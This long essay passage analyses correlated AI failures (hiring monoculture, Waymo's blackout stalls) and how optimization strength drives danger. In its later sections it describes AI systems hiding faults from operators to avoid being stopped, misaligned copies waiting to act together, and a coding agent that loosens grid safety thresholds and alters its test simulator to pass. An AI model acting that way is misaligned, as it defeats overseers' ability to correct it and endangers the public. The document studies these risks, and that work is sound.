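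Customer ratings could have had the opposite effect, because a company earns ratings only by carrying loads, and an early favorite can build up a record while a newcomer has none. But full trucks and high prices kept sending agents to the newcomers. One company with a true reliability of 0.90 started with a rating of 0.25, based on four reviews. It carried 81 loads and finished with a rating of 0.84, so the loop had corrected most of the error.

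When Ezaki and colleagues made prices adjust more slowly, the favorite lost its lead more slowly but ended up in about the same place. The limit on capacity caused most of the decline, and prices mainly affected its speed.

The correction raised the average price from 0.53 to 0.96 and halved the shippers' surplus (the value of their deliveries minus what they paid). It was also unreliable, since in some runs the top three companies still had more than 60% of first choices at the end. Real trucking companies might weaken or strengthen the effect by setting prices strategically, which the simulated ones couldn't do. The simulated ratings were also unrelated to whether a load arrived, so the agents lost nothing by trusting a bad rating.

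A small change to the information agents received worked better than relying on prices to correct the problem. When the platform showed how much room each company had left that day, the agents spread out across the companies from the start. The top three companies' final share was about a third lower than without this information, and the shippers' surplus was twice as high.

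## Monoculture: many systems that fail together

The shipping agents in the freight simulation made similar choices on the first day because they ran on the same model, not because they had influenced one another. Correlated failures come from shared causes such as a common model. A *monoculture* is an area of activity in which one model, or several very similar ones, makes most of the decisions. The word comes from farming, where one disease can ruin the whole harvest if every field has the same crop.

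Many systems can fail together for reasons that have nothing to do with learning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) gives the examples of Amazon's cloud service and the security company CrowdStrike, where trouble with one component disrupted many businesses at once. In an algorithmic monoculture, organizations share a decision rule, so they all make the same mistakes even when the software is running normally, and this is harder to notice than a crash.

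Organizations that train their own models can still make the same mistakes if they use the same data. Suppose a group makes up one in 1,000 of the population. A random training set of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group, and every model trained on it may then reject the group's qualified members. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) proves that cases like this generally require more data. With 5,000 people, the chance of missing the group falls to about 0.7%. Training several models on the same data with different random starting points helps only when the error came from the randomness of training rather than a gap in the data.

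### A better algorithm that leaves both firms worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in 2021 that using the most accurate algorithm available can backfire when other organizations do the same. In their model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm can use its own private algorithm or a more accurate shared one.

In this example with made-up numbers, one applicant is outstanding, the others are ordinary, and any algorithm ranks her either first or last. Each firm's private algorithm ranks her first 50% of the time, independently of the other firm's. The shared algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time.

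| Algorithms in use | Firm A hires her | Firm B hires her | Either firm hires her |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both private | 37.5% | 37.5% | 75% |
| A shared, B private | 52.5% | 32.5% | 85% |
| Both shared | 35% | 35% | 70% |

With private algorithms, she misses out only if both rank her last, which happens 25% of the time. With the shared algorithm, both firms use the same ranking, so she misses out 30% of the time.

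Firm B does better with the shared algorithm whatever firm A does. If A uses its private algorithm, switching raises B's chance from 37.5% to 52.5%. If A uses the shared one, switching raises it from 32.5% to 35%. The same is true for A, so both firms switch, and both end up with a 35% chance instead of 37.5%.

The trap exists only if the shared algorithm ranks her first between two-thirds and 75% of the time. Above 75%, the firms would be better off when both used it. Below two-thirds, a firm would do better to keep its private algorithm when its rival had switched. The proof shows that, under some plausible assumptions, there is a range like this however accurate the private algorithms are.

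### Measuring shared mistakes

Bommasani and colleagues (2022) introduced a measure of *outcome homogenization*, the extent to which separate systems reject the same people. Cohen and colleagues say their results support the idea that shared components and training data make this more common. Toups and colleagues (2023) also warned about people whom every system rejects.

The baseline for judging shared failures is the rate expected if the systems' errors were independent. Suppose three lenders each wrongly turn down 20% of good applicants. All three would reject 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of good applicants if their errors were independent, and 20% if they used identical algorithms. A real figure of 5% would be about six times the rate expected from independent errors.

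Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) measured how often two language models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Their baseline treats all wrong answers as equally likely, so two mistaken models would agree a third of the time on a question with four options and a ninth of the time on one with ten. Agreement above this level looks like evidence of monoculture, but some wrong answers are more plausible than others, which could also raise agreement.

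Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the result depends heavily on the baseline. For example, suppose two models each answer 95% of easy questions and 45% of hard ones correctly, and a test has equal numbers of each. Each model gets 70% right overall. From that score alone, we would expect both to be right or both to be wrong on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the questions. The actual figure would be 70.5%, even if the models' errors on questions of the same difficulty were independent.

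Jo and colleagues tested this on two sets of results, one with 72 language models and 14,042 questions, the other with 451 models and 11,994 questions. When they added question difficulty to the baseline, the excess agreement shrank substantially, and for some pairs of models it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

But difficulty also has to be estimated from the data, where a question counts as hard if many models get it wrong. When Jo and colleagues analyzed OpenAI's models alone, the correlation seemed to vanish, though these models probably have a lot in common, because the analysis treated their shared blind spots as difficult questions. The correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies. This kind of test can therefore miss a monoculture. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

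The choice of baseline matters more for preventing shared errors than for the people harmed by them. If every available model gives a patient the same wrong answer, a second opinion from another of them won't help, whether the cause is shared training data or a difficult question. A model trained on different data could avoid a blind spot that comes from the shared data, but not a mistake that any system would make with the information available.

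Similarity isn't always a sign of shared mistakes either. Burtch studied 61,565 programs submitted to 285 coding contests between 2019 and mid-2026. Many programs need an arbitrary starting number, or "seed", to make their random choices repeatable. By May 2026, 91.9% of the programs with a seed used 42, a joke from a comic novel. AI assistants seem to have helped spread this choice. The wording of the code also became more alike after ChatGPT's release, but Burtch found no such trend in the contestants' approaches to the problems. Contestants may have left routine details to the AI while choosing the method themselves. Contests reward people for being different, though, so this may not hold in ordinary work.

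### Does monoculture leave more people without jobs?

One firm after another rejected Kyle Behm, an American job applicant. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. The most familiar objection to monoculture is that a person rejected by one algorithm has nowhere else to apply, and cases like this make that objection persuasive.

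In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reject this objection as a general argument, although Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 proof. If 90 firms each hire one person from 100 candidates, ten people will be without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. With a shared algorithm, the first firm hires the top candidate, the next firm hires the runner-up, and so on. Someone rejected by one firm can therefore still get a job at another.

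If each firm hired everyone who scored above a fixed cut-off, more people would be hired if firms used different algorithms, because each candidate would have more chances to pass. But firms would have to create more jobs, and Hedden and Raghavan see no reason to expect that.

Monoculture could still shut out a particular group, such as people of one race. It seems much less likely that 90 algorithms would all put a group in the bottom 10% than that one would. But when firms use different algorithms, people can miss out without being at the bottom of any ranking. Suppose firm 1 ranks three candidates A, B, C and firm 2 ranks them C, B, A. Each firm hires its first choice, so B gets no job despite coming second in both rankings. Whether monoculture or a mixture is worse for a group depends on the algorithms. If every algorithm puts some group at the very bottom, monoculture is certain to exclude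 one. If none does, monoculture can't exclude a whole group this way, but a mixture of algorithms still could.

The same example is relevant to the worry that monoculture would keep the same people out of work year after year. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, they hire A and C again, whereas a shared algorithm that reversed its ranking would change who missed out. A shared algorithm may also make discrimination easier to find, because investigators have only one ranking to examine.

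Hedden and Raghavan also consider whether monoculture gives people too little or too much control over their prospects. If every firm reuses an applicant's first score, improving the application after a rejection doesn't help. A single algorithm also gives everyone the same target to game. But applicants can still game one firm's algorithm when firms use different ones, and people with more money can afford to send more applications. These effects don't clearly favor either a shared algorithm or different ones.

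These arguments work because the number of jobs is fixed, so one person's wrongful rejection is another person's offer. They show that monoculture needn't increase the number of people without work, but they don't make it fair to reject Behm for a reason unrelated to the job. They also don't show that firms will hire the right people.

### What a pool of algorithms can recover

Hedden and Raghavan find the argument about information stronger. Several independent algorithms together provide more information about the candidates than one algorithm of the same quality. In a model by Peng and Garg (2024), as the number of firms with independent algorithms grows, it becomes nearly certain that only the best candidates will get jobs. This holds only if very large errors are rare enough. If they are common, a weak candidate can easily get one extremely high score, and hiring becomes close to random.

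Real errors aren't independent, which reduces the advantage of using many algorithms. Human recruiters tend to overrate attractive candidates, for example, and algorithms often use the same résumés and profiles. Firms also have a reason to seek information that their competitors lack. Hedden and Raghavan cite a result that when firms choose freely between shared and independent methods, they reach an outcome at least half as good as the best possible one. The loss is therefore limited, but it could still be large.

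The loss is also partly avoidable. An *ensemble* combines several algorithms into one, for example by averaging their scores. If each of 25 firms has an independent estimate of a candidate with a typical error of 0.5, the average of all 25 has a typical error of 0.1. Hedden and Raghavan simulated hiring from 1,000 candidates. A shared ensemble chose slightly better candidates than separate algorithms did, and an ordinary shared algorithm did somewhat worse than both. The ensemble was still a monoculture, since every firm used the same ranking, but it combined all the information from the separate algorithms.

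Over time, relying on one system can also keep an early mistake from being corrected. Suppose the best restaurant in a city gets a few unlucky bad reviews when it opens. If everyone follows one recommender, it may stop suggesting the restaurant and never receive the reviews that would correct the first ones. With several recommenders that don't share data, another may continue to send customers there. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, in a simple model of such choices, people who share all their information are more likely to miss the better of two options in the long run.

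This problem is smaller in hiring, because firms can't all employ the same person and have to try others. Even so, separate algorithms did better than an ordinary shared one in simulations with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring. An ensemble again made the best choices overall. Real platforms also try out uncertain options on purpose, and some users ignore recommendations, so the platforms may learn enough anyway.

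An ensemble solves only part of the problem, because averaging can't remove a mistake that all its models make. Someone also has to collect the information and maintain the separate models. If that information is the opinions of hundreds of hiring managers, collecting it could defeat the purpose of using an algorithm. Companies may also prefer to buy one cheap model.

### When nobody gains from a rejection

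The argument about fixed numbers doesn't apply to many of the harms in earlier sections. If a sepsis model misses the same kind of patient in every hospital, no other patient gets better treatment as a result. A chatbot that encourages one person's delusion doesn't protect anyone else from harm. In these cases, a second system with different faults could reduce the total harm instead of moving it to another person.

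Hedden and Raghavan say that lending and college admissions are roughly like hiring, but leave medicine and criminal justice to later work. The match with lending is inexact because a bank that wrongly rejects good borrowers might lend less instead of finding other borrowers. Their model also leaves out simultaneous failures. The number of jobs stays the same even if all the hiring mistakes happen on one day, but the timing of mistakes can matter a great deal to an emergency service.

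### One safeguard and 829 cars

Many of Waymo's driverless cars failed together during the San Francisco blackout of December 20, 2025. The cars sent remote assistants so many requests to confirm crossings at dark traffic signals that a backlog formed. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

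According to Waymo, the cars had no notable trouble for the first five hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, and at about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended the service. Over the whole period, the cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. In more than 96% of these, the car drove on by itself, so somebody had to move it in fewer than 64. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams.

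A safeguard can work for hours and then fail quickly. Suppose remote assistants can answer 40 requests a minute from cars. They can keep up with 35 a minute, but at 50 the queue grows by ten every minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait five minutes. Each car is following the same cautious rule as before, but the waiting cars now block traffic.

The Voice of San Francisco reported from a later city hearing that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Even if none of them had to help cars elsewhere, that is about one assistant for every 12 cars that entered the affected area.

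People designed the rule that caused the backlog; it wasn't learned in training. Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during early deployment and had not adapted them to a much larger fleet. The cars probably use learned networks to recognize a dark signal, but in its accounts Waymo doesn't separate the learned parts from the designed ones or attribute the backlog to a learned error. So although the blackout is good evidence about correlated failure, it is weak evidence about learned proxies. Koopman, the self-driving expert who blamed the company's operations, told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began having trouble.

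San Francisco's account is less favorable than Waymo's. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, told the hearing that problems with driverless cars began almost immediately. Her staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. She said city crews had to move many of the stalled cars, but Waymo's filing mentions only two that the company knew first responders had moved. At an earlier meeting with regulators, Waymo acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which its cars obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

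SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, notes in its summary of the hearing that the hotline was slow partly because of the same surge in requests. So the cars needed help for the same reason that the people trying to clear them couldn't get through. A backup gives little protection if it fails under the same conditions as the system it supports.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and it can now mark a region as blacked out. Cars in that region no longer need to ask for remote confirmation at dark signals, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This should prevent the same backlog, but it also removes a human check from every car in the region. If the cars' shared software misjudges a certain kind of intersection, no remote worker will catch the mistake.

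The fix also depends on reaching the cars. The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith pointed out that if all wireless communication had failed, the cars couldn't have received remote help. His *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* called for emergency plans that cover both lost communications and overwhelmed remote assistants. An earthquake could cause both at once, and blocked streets would then do far more harm.

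### A good average and a shared fault

Waymo's cars are still no more dangerous than human drivers on an ordinary day. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a US research group funded by car insurers, compares the two in four cities. Over about 50 million driverless miles, the cars were involved in 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. For all crashes serious enough to report to the police, their rate was 68% lower overall but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

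Waymo's own safety figures are similar, with 82% (841) fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,025. An evening of blocked streets seems minor by comparison, but crash rates leave out some of the harm. They don't count an ambulance delayed by a stalled car, and an average per mile is little help in estimating how many cars might fail in the same hour.

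A more recent example of a shared fault occurred on freeways. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into construction zones, which the department called "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It was the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in California that year. The company then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order didn't apply (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

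If a human driver enters a construction zone, that is a reason to retrain or ban that driver, but not everyone else in five metropolitan areas. Waymo's cars share software, so an error by a few of them is evidence about all of them, and Waymo had reason to keep the whole fleet off freeways. This was the second halt in a year, which suggests that fixing the fault may be harder than finding it.

### Would advanced AI systems go wrong together?

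The stakes would be much higher with AI systems that could resist being switched off. The concern with such systems is *alignment*, whether a system pursues what its developers intended. There is a case that the advanced systems of any one period would all be aligned or all be misaligned.

The main reason to expect a monoculture is cost. Training an advanced model is likely to cost far more than running it, so its developer can afford to run many copies. Most other organizations would find it cheaper to pay for access than to train their own model. Companies that did train their own would have a strong reason to copy a method that had already worked, because a failed attempt would be expensive. Developers may also use each generation of AI to help build the next, and the faults of one generation could carry over.

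If this is right, people couldn't count on trustworthy systems to keep untrustworthy ones in check. It would also be much more important to get the first advanced system right, because later ones would probably share any flaw it had.

The weak point in this argument is the step from similar methods to similar goals. Developers can train the same model further for different jobs, which might change its goals as well as its behavior. A defender of the argument could answer that a very general model already has the abilities it needs, so further training mostly selects a task without changing any deeper goal. Which view is right depends on how such models represent their goals, if they have any.

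Competitors have sometimes converged on similar designs. By the Second World War, rival air forces flew broadly similar metal monoplane fighters. But the designers of the first atomic bombs developed two different types at once because they weren't sure which would work, and both did. High stakes can therefore be a reason to try different designs as well as to imitate rivals.

In Vaid's experiments on present models, even models from the same company cheated at quite different rates. Copies of one model also behaved differently depending on what they had read. The copies shared a tendency to cheat in certain circumstances, so they were likely to all cheat only if they all met those circumstances.

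Copies might find it easy to cooperate, but this isn't guaranteed. Two copies negotiating for different clients could each try to get the better price for its own client. Humans are also built much alike, and they often fail to cooperate.

In the most worrying version of the argument, misaligned copies would behave well until they could all act at once, so people would get no warning. Critics reply that less capable systems would try to deceive people earlier and get caught, just as people who could never seize power still lie about small things. But AI systems might instead wait, as a crew planning a mutiny may stay quiet until it has enough support to win. If they learned to judge their chances before they could succeed, there might be no failed attempt to learn from, even if their abilities improved gradually.

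A system that follows a shallow heuristic can't hold back until a better moment, because that requires predicting what would happen if it acted now. Its faults appear whenever the conditions trigger them, and a blackout or a bad update can create those conditions for a whole fleet within the same hour.

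## The case that optimization strength decides the danger

Many researchers think a system's ability to wait for a better moment to act matters more than the number of copies. In their view, danger depends mainly on *optimization strength*, how hard a process selects for a high score on its target, either in training or when the system runs. Wide use multiplies ordinary accidents, but a strong enough optimizer can turn a small flaw in its target into a disaster even if only one copy exists.

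### Measuring strength in nats

Optimization strength is easiest to measure in *best-of-n sampling*. A language model writes n answers to a question, a scoring program rates them, and the user sees only the highest-rated one. As n increases, the selected answers differ more from the model's usual ones.

Researchers measure this difference with the *KL divergence*. For each winning answer, they divide its probability with selection by its probability without selection, take the natural logarithm, and average over all winning answers. The unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits.

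To calculate this for best-of-n, rank all possible answers by score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Without selection, every rank u is equally likely. With selection, rank u becomes n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely, because any of the n answers could be the winner and the other n − 1 must all rank below it. The average logarithm of that ratio is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Picking the best of 1,024 answers therefore moves the output by about 5.9 nats, and picking the best of 60,000 moves it by 10. Once the number of answers is large, each doubling adds only about 0.69 nats.

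*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is an upper limit. If a model has only two equally likely answers, selection can move it by at most 0.69 nats, because selection can do no more than produce the better answer every time. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice.

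Nats also can't be used to compare different methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that reinforcement learning used far more nats than best-of-n for a similar effect. A change that doesn't affect the score, such as starting every answer with the same word, also adds nats. The measure can show how strongly one method is optimizing, but not whether a chess program optimizes more strongly than a news feed.

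### Why more optimization helps at first and then hurts

Gao and colleagues studied what happens when developers optimize increasingly hard against a *reward model*, a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its outputs and optimized against those. They treated the large model's rating as the true score and the smaller model's rating as a proxy for it.

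As optimization increased, the proxy score kept rising, but the true score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the true score followed this formula:

true score = d × (α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the reward model. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true score peaks at 1 when n is 148. It falls to 0.66 when n is 60,000 and to 0 when n is about 24 million, which is the same score as with no selection.

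Larger reward models made the decline smaller. The size of the language model that wrote the answers hardly mattered, because the true score peaked at almost the same number of nats for a model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion. The experiment tested only these two sizes, both from the GPT-3 generation. Still, the result is a reason to distinguish optimization strength from model size.

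Gao and colleagues think the main cause of the fall was that selection favored answers unlike those the reward model had been trained on. Longer answers might have been better in its training data, but beyond some length they stop improving. The pneumonia classifier also did worse in new conditions, on images from a new hospital, but with a reward model the optimization itself creates those conditions. Random errors in the proxy don't explain the fall. If quality and error both follow bell curves with the same spread, an answer that scores 4 points above average on the proxy is, on average, 2 points better in quality, so a higher proxy score still means a better answer on average.

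Competition for resources can produce the same rise and fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, whose theorem concerns goods that an objective leaves out, illustrate this with a recommender system. Its designers value the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety and community well-being. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of these four amounts can add up to at most 100.

Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 3 each, variety and well-being start at 6 each, and the system's objective includes only revenue and engagement quality. The total of all four starts at 18. As the system raises revenue and engagement quality, the total climbs to 20, with all four at 5. After that, any further gain in revenue or engagement quality is smaller than the resulting loss in variety and well-being. If variety and well-being can't fall below zero, the total ends at 14.1.

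### Rare but enormous errors

Whether harder selection eventually stops helping depends on the proxy's worst errors. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve as they get larger.

Suppose the quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve, and the scoring program usually measures it perfectly. But one answer in 1,000, regardless of quality, triggers a bug that adds 100 to 1,000 points to its score. The table shows quality in standard deviations above the average answer, and each standard deviation is worth one point.

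| Answers sampled | Nats | Chance that a bugged answer wins | Average quality of the winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | nearly 100% | about 0 |

Strictly speaking, an error with a maximum isn't heavy-tailed, but over this range it has the same effect.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved general versions of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. With heavy-tailed errors, a model can reach any proxy score while being no more useful than before, even if its developers penalize it for departing from its original behavior. With light-tailed errors that are independent of quality, true quality rises without limit as developers weaken the penalty. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

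Kwa and colleagues then examined two public reward models and found that their scores looked light-tailed. That is mildly reassuring, but they doubt that real errors are independent of quality. The decline that Gao and colleagues saw also suggests that the errors aren't independent.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out when too much optimization is useless and when it is harmful. When the error has a much heavier tail than the goal, selecting more strictly can make the true result worse. For such cases, the paper suggests a rough limit: if the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, it may be counterproductive to select more strictly than the top 14%. Best-of-1,024 selects roughly the top 0.1%, which would need a correlation of about 0.9999995 by the same rule. In the worst case, where the largest errors occur with the worst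 outcomes, the true result can get worse without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends the analysis to errors that depend on the goal.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a fixed limit on optimization, because nobody can find in advance the point where more optimization becomes harmful. Gao and colleagues predicted the result for 60,000 samples from data on 1,000 or fewer, but only because they had a true score to check against, and nobody has such a score for everything people want from an AI system. Maier and colleagues also call the harmful case a plausible default. That claim is harder to support, because the proofs cover only particular kinds of distribution and the tests by Kwa and colleagues are evidence against it.

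Better data raises the limit slowly. In Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the amount of optimization that a proxy can support, measured in nats, grows with the logarithm of the number of human comparisons used to build it. Doubling that amount requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 10,000 to 100 million if every comparison is relevant. The formula closely fitted the paper's experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. If the formula holds more widely, strong optimizers will soon need more human judgments than anyone can collect.

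Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest another remedy, in which people revise the target at regular intervals as the world changes. In their model, this can keep optimization beneficial, but only if the system lets people revise its target.

### Why a planner would be harder to correct

Suppose an agent will earn 1,000 points if it finishes a job, but only 100 if its operators stop it early. If it reports a fault in its work, there is a 50% chance they will stop it, so its expected score is 550 points. Hiding the fault would take effort worth 50 points and leave it with 950. An agent that compares these outcomes hides the fault, although nobody rewarded it for hiding anything.

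Maier and colleagues argue that this is a general tendency. Human control rules out some ways to score well, so strong optimization favors systems that resist control. A planner could also find a way around each new safeguard. The harm it could do has no obvious limit, since it can use what it gains to gain more.

A shallow rule does not resist being changed. When developers change a spam filter's cut-off, the filter does nothing to preserve the old one. The harm such a rule can do is also limited by the number of cases it handles.

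But a system doesn't have to plan to escape correction. Training can reward behavior that hides faults, as it did for the models that learned to convince human evaluators without becoming more accurate. Such a system is limited to tricks that worked in training or happen to work elsewhere, whereas a planner could invent a trick to get around a safeguard it has never encountered.

Marklund and colleagues, who argue that catastrophe comes from competence, describe a coding agent at an electricity company. Its objective rewards fewer outages and good results in simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes, which leaves the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent that acted at random would struggle even to get a code change accepted.

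That last comparison depends on somebody reviewing the changes. Nobody reviewed the orders from Knight Capital's faulty server, which lost more than $460 million without any competence. The comparison is convincing evidence of what a planner could do to a well-guarded system, but weak evidence of what a simple program could do with direct access.

Once the designers realized that the agent could change the thresholds, they could easily forbid it. Marklund and colleagues think the real difficulty is the number of loopholes. An objective is safe only if it identifies a good outcome that the agent can bring about. If each good outcome were achievable in only one situation in a million, the objective would need to identify about a million of them. This estimate assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals little about the others. The researchers relax the assumption by letting the agent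 generalize within groups of similar outcomes. The agent still can't generalize from one group to another, as people often can.

They also prove that, under mild conditions, some flawed objective would make a weak enough optimizer better than no useful system. This resembles the early part of the curve that Gao and colleagues measured. Limiting optimization would therefore give up only some of the benefits.

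A later paper by the same researchers, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), proposes a scale for how bad an outcome is. One end is the value of the world if nobody deployed the system. The other is the value of a world with no connection to what people want, such as an arbitrary rearrangement of everything in it. If these are worth 100 and 0, a robot that breaks a vase might leave the world at 99.99, while a system that leaves it at 40 has undone 60% of the difference. The scale measures outcomes regardless of how a system produces them, so in principle a shallow rule in wide use could also score very low.

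### Millions of systems with measurable targets

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a disaster in which no single machine is dominant. He argues that machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can test which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not, in the same way, whether voting for her would help create the society Bob wants. A police force might reduce reported crime, or make people feel safe, by suppressing complaints and hiding its failures.

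For a while, people notice such problems and improve the targets. As the economy becomes more complex, these repairs also come to rely on trial and error with measurable targets. Eventually, large reforms meet opposition from "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals". People may be getting richer throughout, so there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

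In the second part of Christiano's account, some systems learn to seek influence. They behave well as long as it benefits them, and stop when people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. A war or a natural disaster might set off these failures, each of which pushes other systems further from the conditions they were trained for.

The first part seems to support the view that simple systems are dangerous in large numbers. A critic who read it as a claim about narrow systems, which lack general reasoning, raised four objections:

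- Hiding police failures from people who are trying to expose them takes general reasoning. A narrow system couldn't easily learn it from feedback, since a cover-up may take months to succeed or fail. A system that could reason so well could probably also learn to follow a vague instruction, and wouldn't need a crude target.
- The pressure to chase measurable targets may be weak. Large technology companies have plenty of money in reserve, voters rarely study new laws closely, and governments already regulate banks and hospitals to prevent much smaller harms.
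- Competition between countries might not force whole societies to accept bad targets, because a military lead may depend on a few important technologies.
- Millions of simple optimizers might push in different directions and mostly cancel out.

The critic later added that Christiano had probably not intended this argument. Christiano replied that he hadn't meant to separate narrow systems from agents. He had in mind systems that understand what they are doing. The trial and error comes from people, who choose between systems based on results they can measure.

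On this reading, Christiano's account describes strong optimizers in wide use, so it isn't evidence that weak ones would be enough. The objection about general reasoning also supports the case for strength, because sustained resistance to reform does seem to require planning. But the planning needn't happen in the software, since a company that profits from a feed-ranking formula can lobby against reform.

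Whether the effects of simple optimizers cancel out depends on how independent the systems are. Suppose a million systems each push some quantity up or down by one unit. If the systems are independent and each direction is equally likely, the net effect is typically around 1,000 units. If a shared target makes 51% of them push upwards, the net effect is about 20,000 units upwards. The objection is reasonable for systems with unrelated targets, but much weaker for systems run by companies that all reward engagement or all use the same model.

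### Automated firms and incompetent institutions

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, describes a different way for many systems to act together. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (Kendiukhov, 2026) summarizes his scenario, in which automated firms trade with one another until they form an interlocking network. Each part looks acceptable to deploy, and none acts against its owners. But trade between machines becomes too fast and too opaque for governments to follow, and the network as a whole gradually comes to serve ends incompatible with human survival.

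Because the firms supply one another, their effects could reinforce each other. Removing one firm would also achieve little if the others could replace it. The scenario doesn't require any firm to plan the outcome, although firms that run themselves would surely plan a lot. Its weakest assumption is that governments fall so far behind, since they can regulate a market without understanding every transaction.

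Kendiukhov thinks it is a mistake to count on governments and companies to respond well. Most stories about artificial superintelligence (ASI) concern whether a brilliant machine could defeat a reasonably competent civilization. He asks what a moderately capable machine could do to a civilization that responds badly. For example, a government might order a laboratory to switch off its safety filters to help industry, a company might skip a safety method that adds 2% to its costs, and some people might openly help a dangerous system because they admire it or expect to profit.

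One of his real examples comes from OpenAI, where a programming error reversed the sign of a model's reward. Human raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the reversed reward trained the model to be as explicit as possible. The team was asleep and found out only when the training run had finished. Optimization had pushed the model hard towards the opposite of what its developers wanted, without any planning by the model. No users were exposed to the model.

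If Kendiukhov is right, danger depends on how strong a system is compared with the people and institutions that try to stop it, so a weaker system can be dangerous when they are ineffective. The AI systems he describes are weak only by the standards of superintelligence. They pursue bad goals and are still slightly better than people in the fields that matter. With simple rules, bad institutions mainly delay correction, as happened with the original sepsis model.

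A reader of Kendiukhov's post objected that a disaster large enough to kill everyone is much less likely unless AI rapidly improves itself. A smaller disaster might halt AI development by disrupting research laboratories or chip factories. That limits the worst case, but smaller disasters could still cause a great deal of harm.

### How wide use creates strong selection

Wide deployment can make optimization stronger, so breadth and strength are not simply rival explanations for the danger. A company with a billion users can test 1,000 versions of its feed on a million people each. If 5% of people click on something, chance alone changes the measured rate by about 0.02 percentage points, so the company can detect very small differences between versions. With only a million users in total, each version would be tested on 1,000 people, chance would change the rate by about 0.7 points, and most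 of those differences would be too small to detect.

Selection accumulates over repeated tests. If the company tries ten new versions every week and keeps the best, each choice contributes at most 1.4 nats of selection, and a year of choices at most 73. To select as strongly in one step, it would have to compare about 10³² versions. These figures are upper limits because test results are noisy and new versions are often much alike. But the selection can be strong even if no version of the feed plans anything, as with the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' simulations.

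El-Mhamdi and Hoang give the example of a very simple recommender that recommends a number. The user says whether a higher or lower number would be better, and the next recommendation moves in that direction by a step that shrinks over time. Versions of the recommender differ only in the size of this step. As users see more numbers, their stated preferences drift further towards those numbers, and the test underestimates this drift.

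The researchers compared 100,000 versions. Test scores and true scores had a correlation of 0.8, which would normally suggest a useful test. But the version with the highest test score, 61,099, had a true score of only 986. The highest true score was 56,539. Each version was as shallow as a rule can be, and picking one from 100,000 is about 10.5 nats of selection.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang present this as a suggestive illustration, not as strong evidence about real recommenders. They suspect that feedback between a widely used system and its users can also produce heavy-tailed errors. If so, wide use would both increase selection and make strong selection more dangerous.

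Stronger optimization can also lead to wider deployment, because customers prefer systems that do their work better and are likely to choose a more capable model. The systems that optimize hardest may therefore also be the most widely used, which makes the effects of optimization strength and wide deployment hard to separate in records of real accidents.

### Strong or weak, narrow or wide

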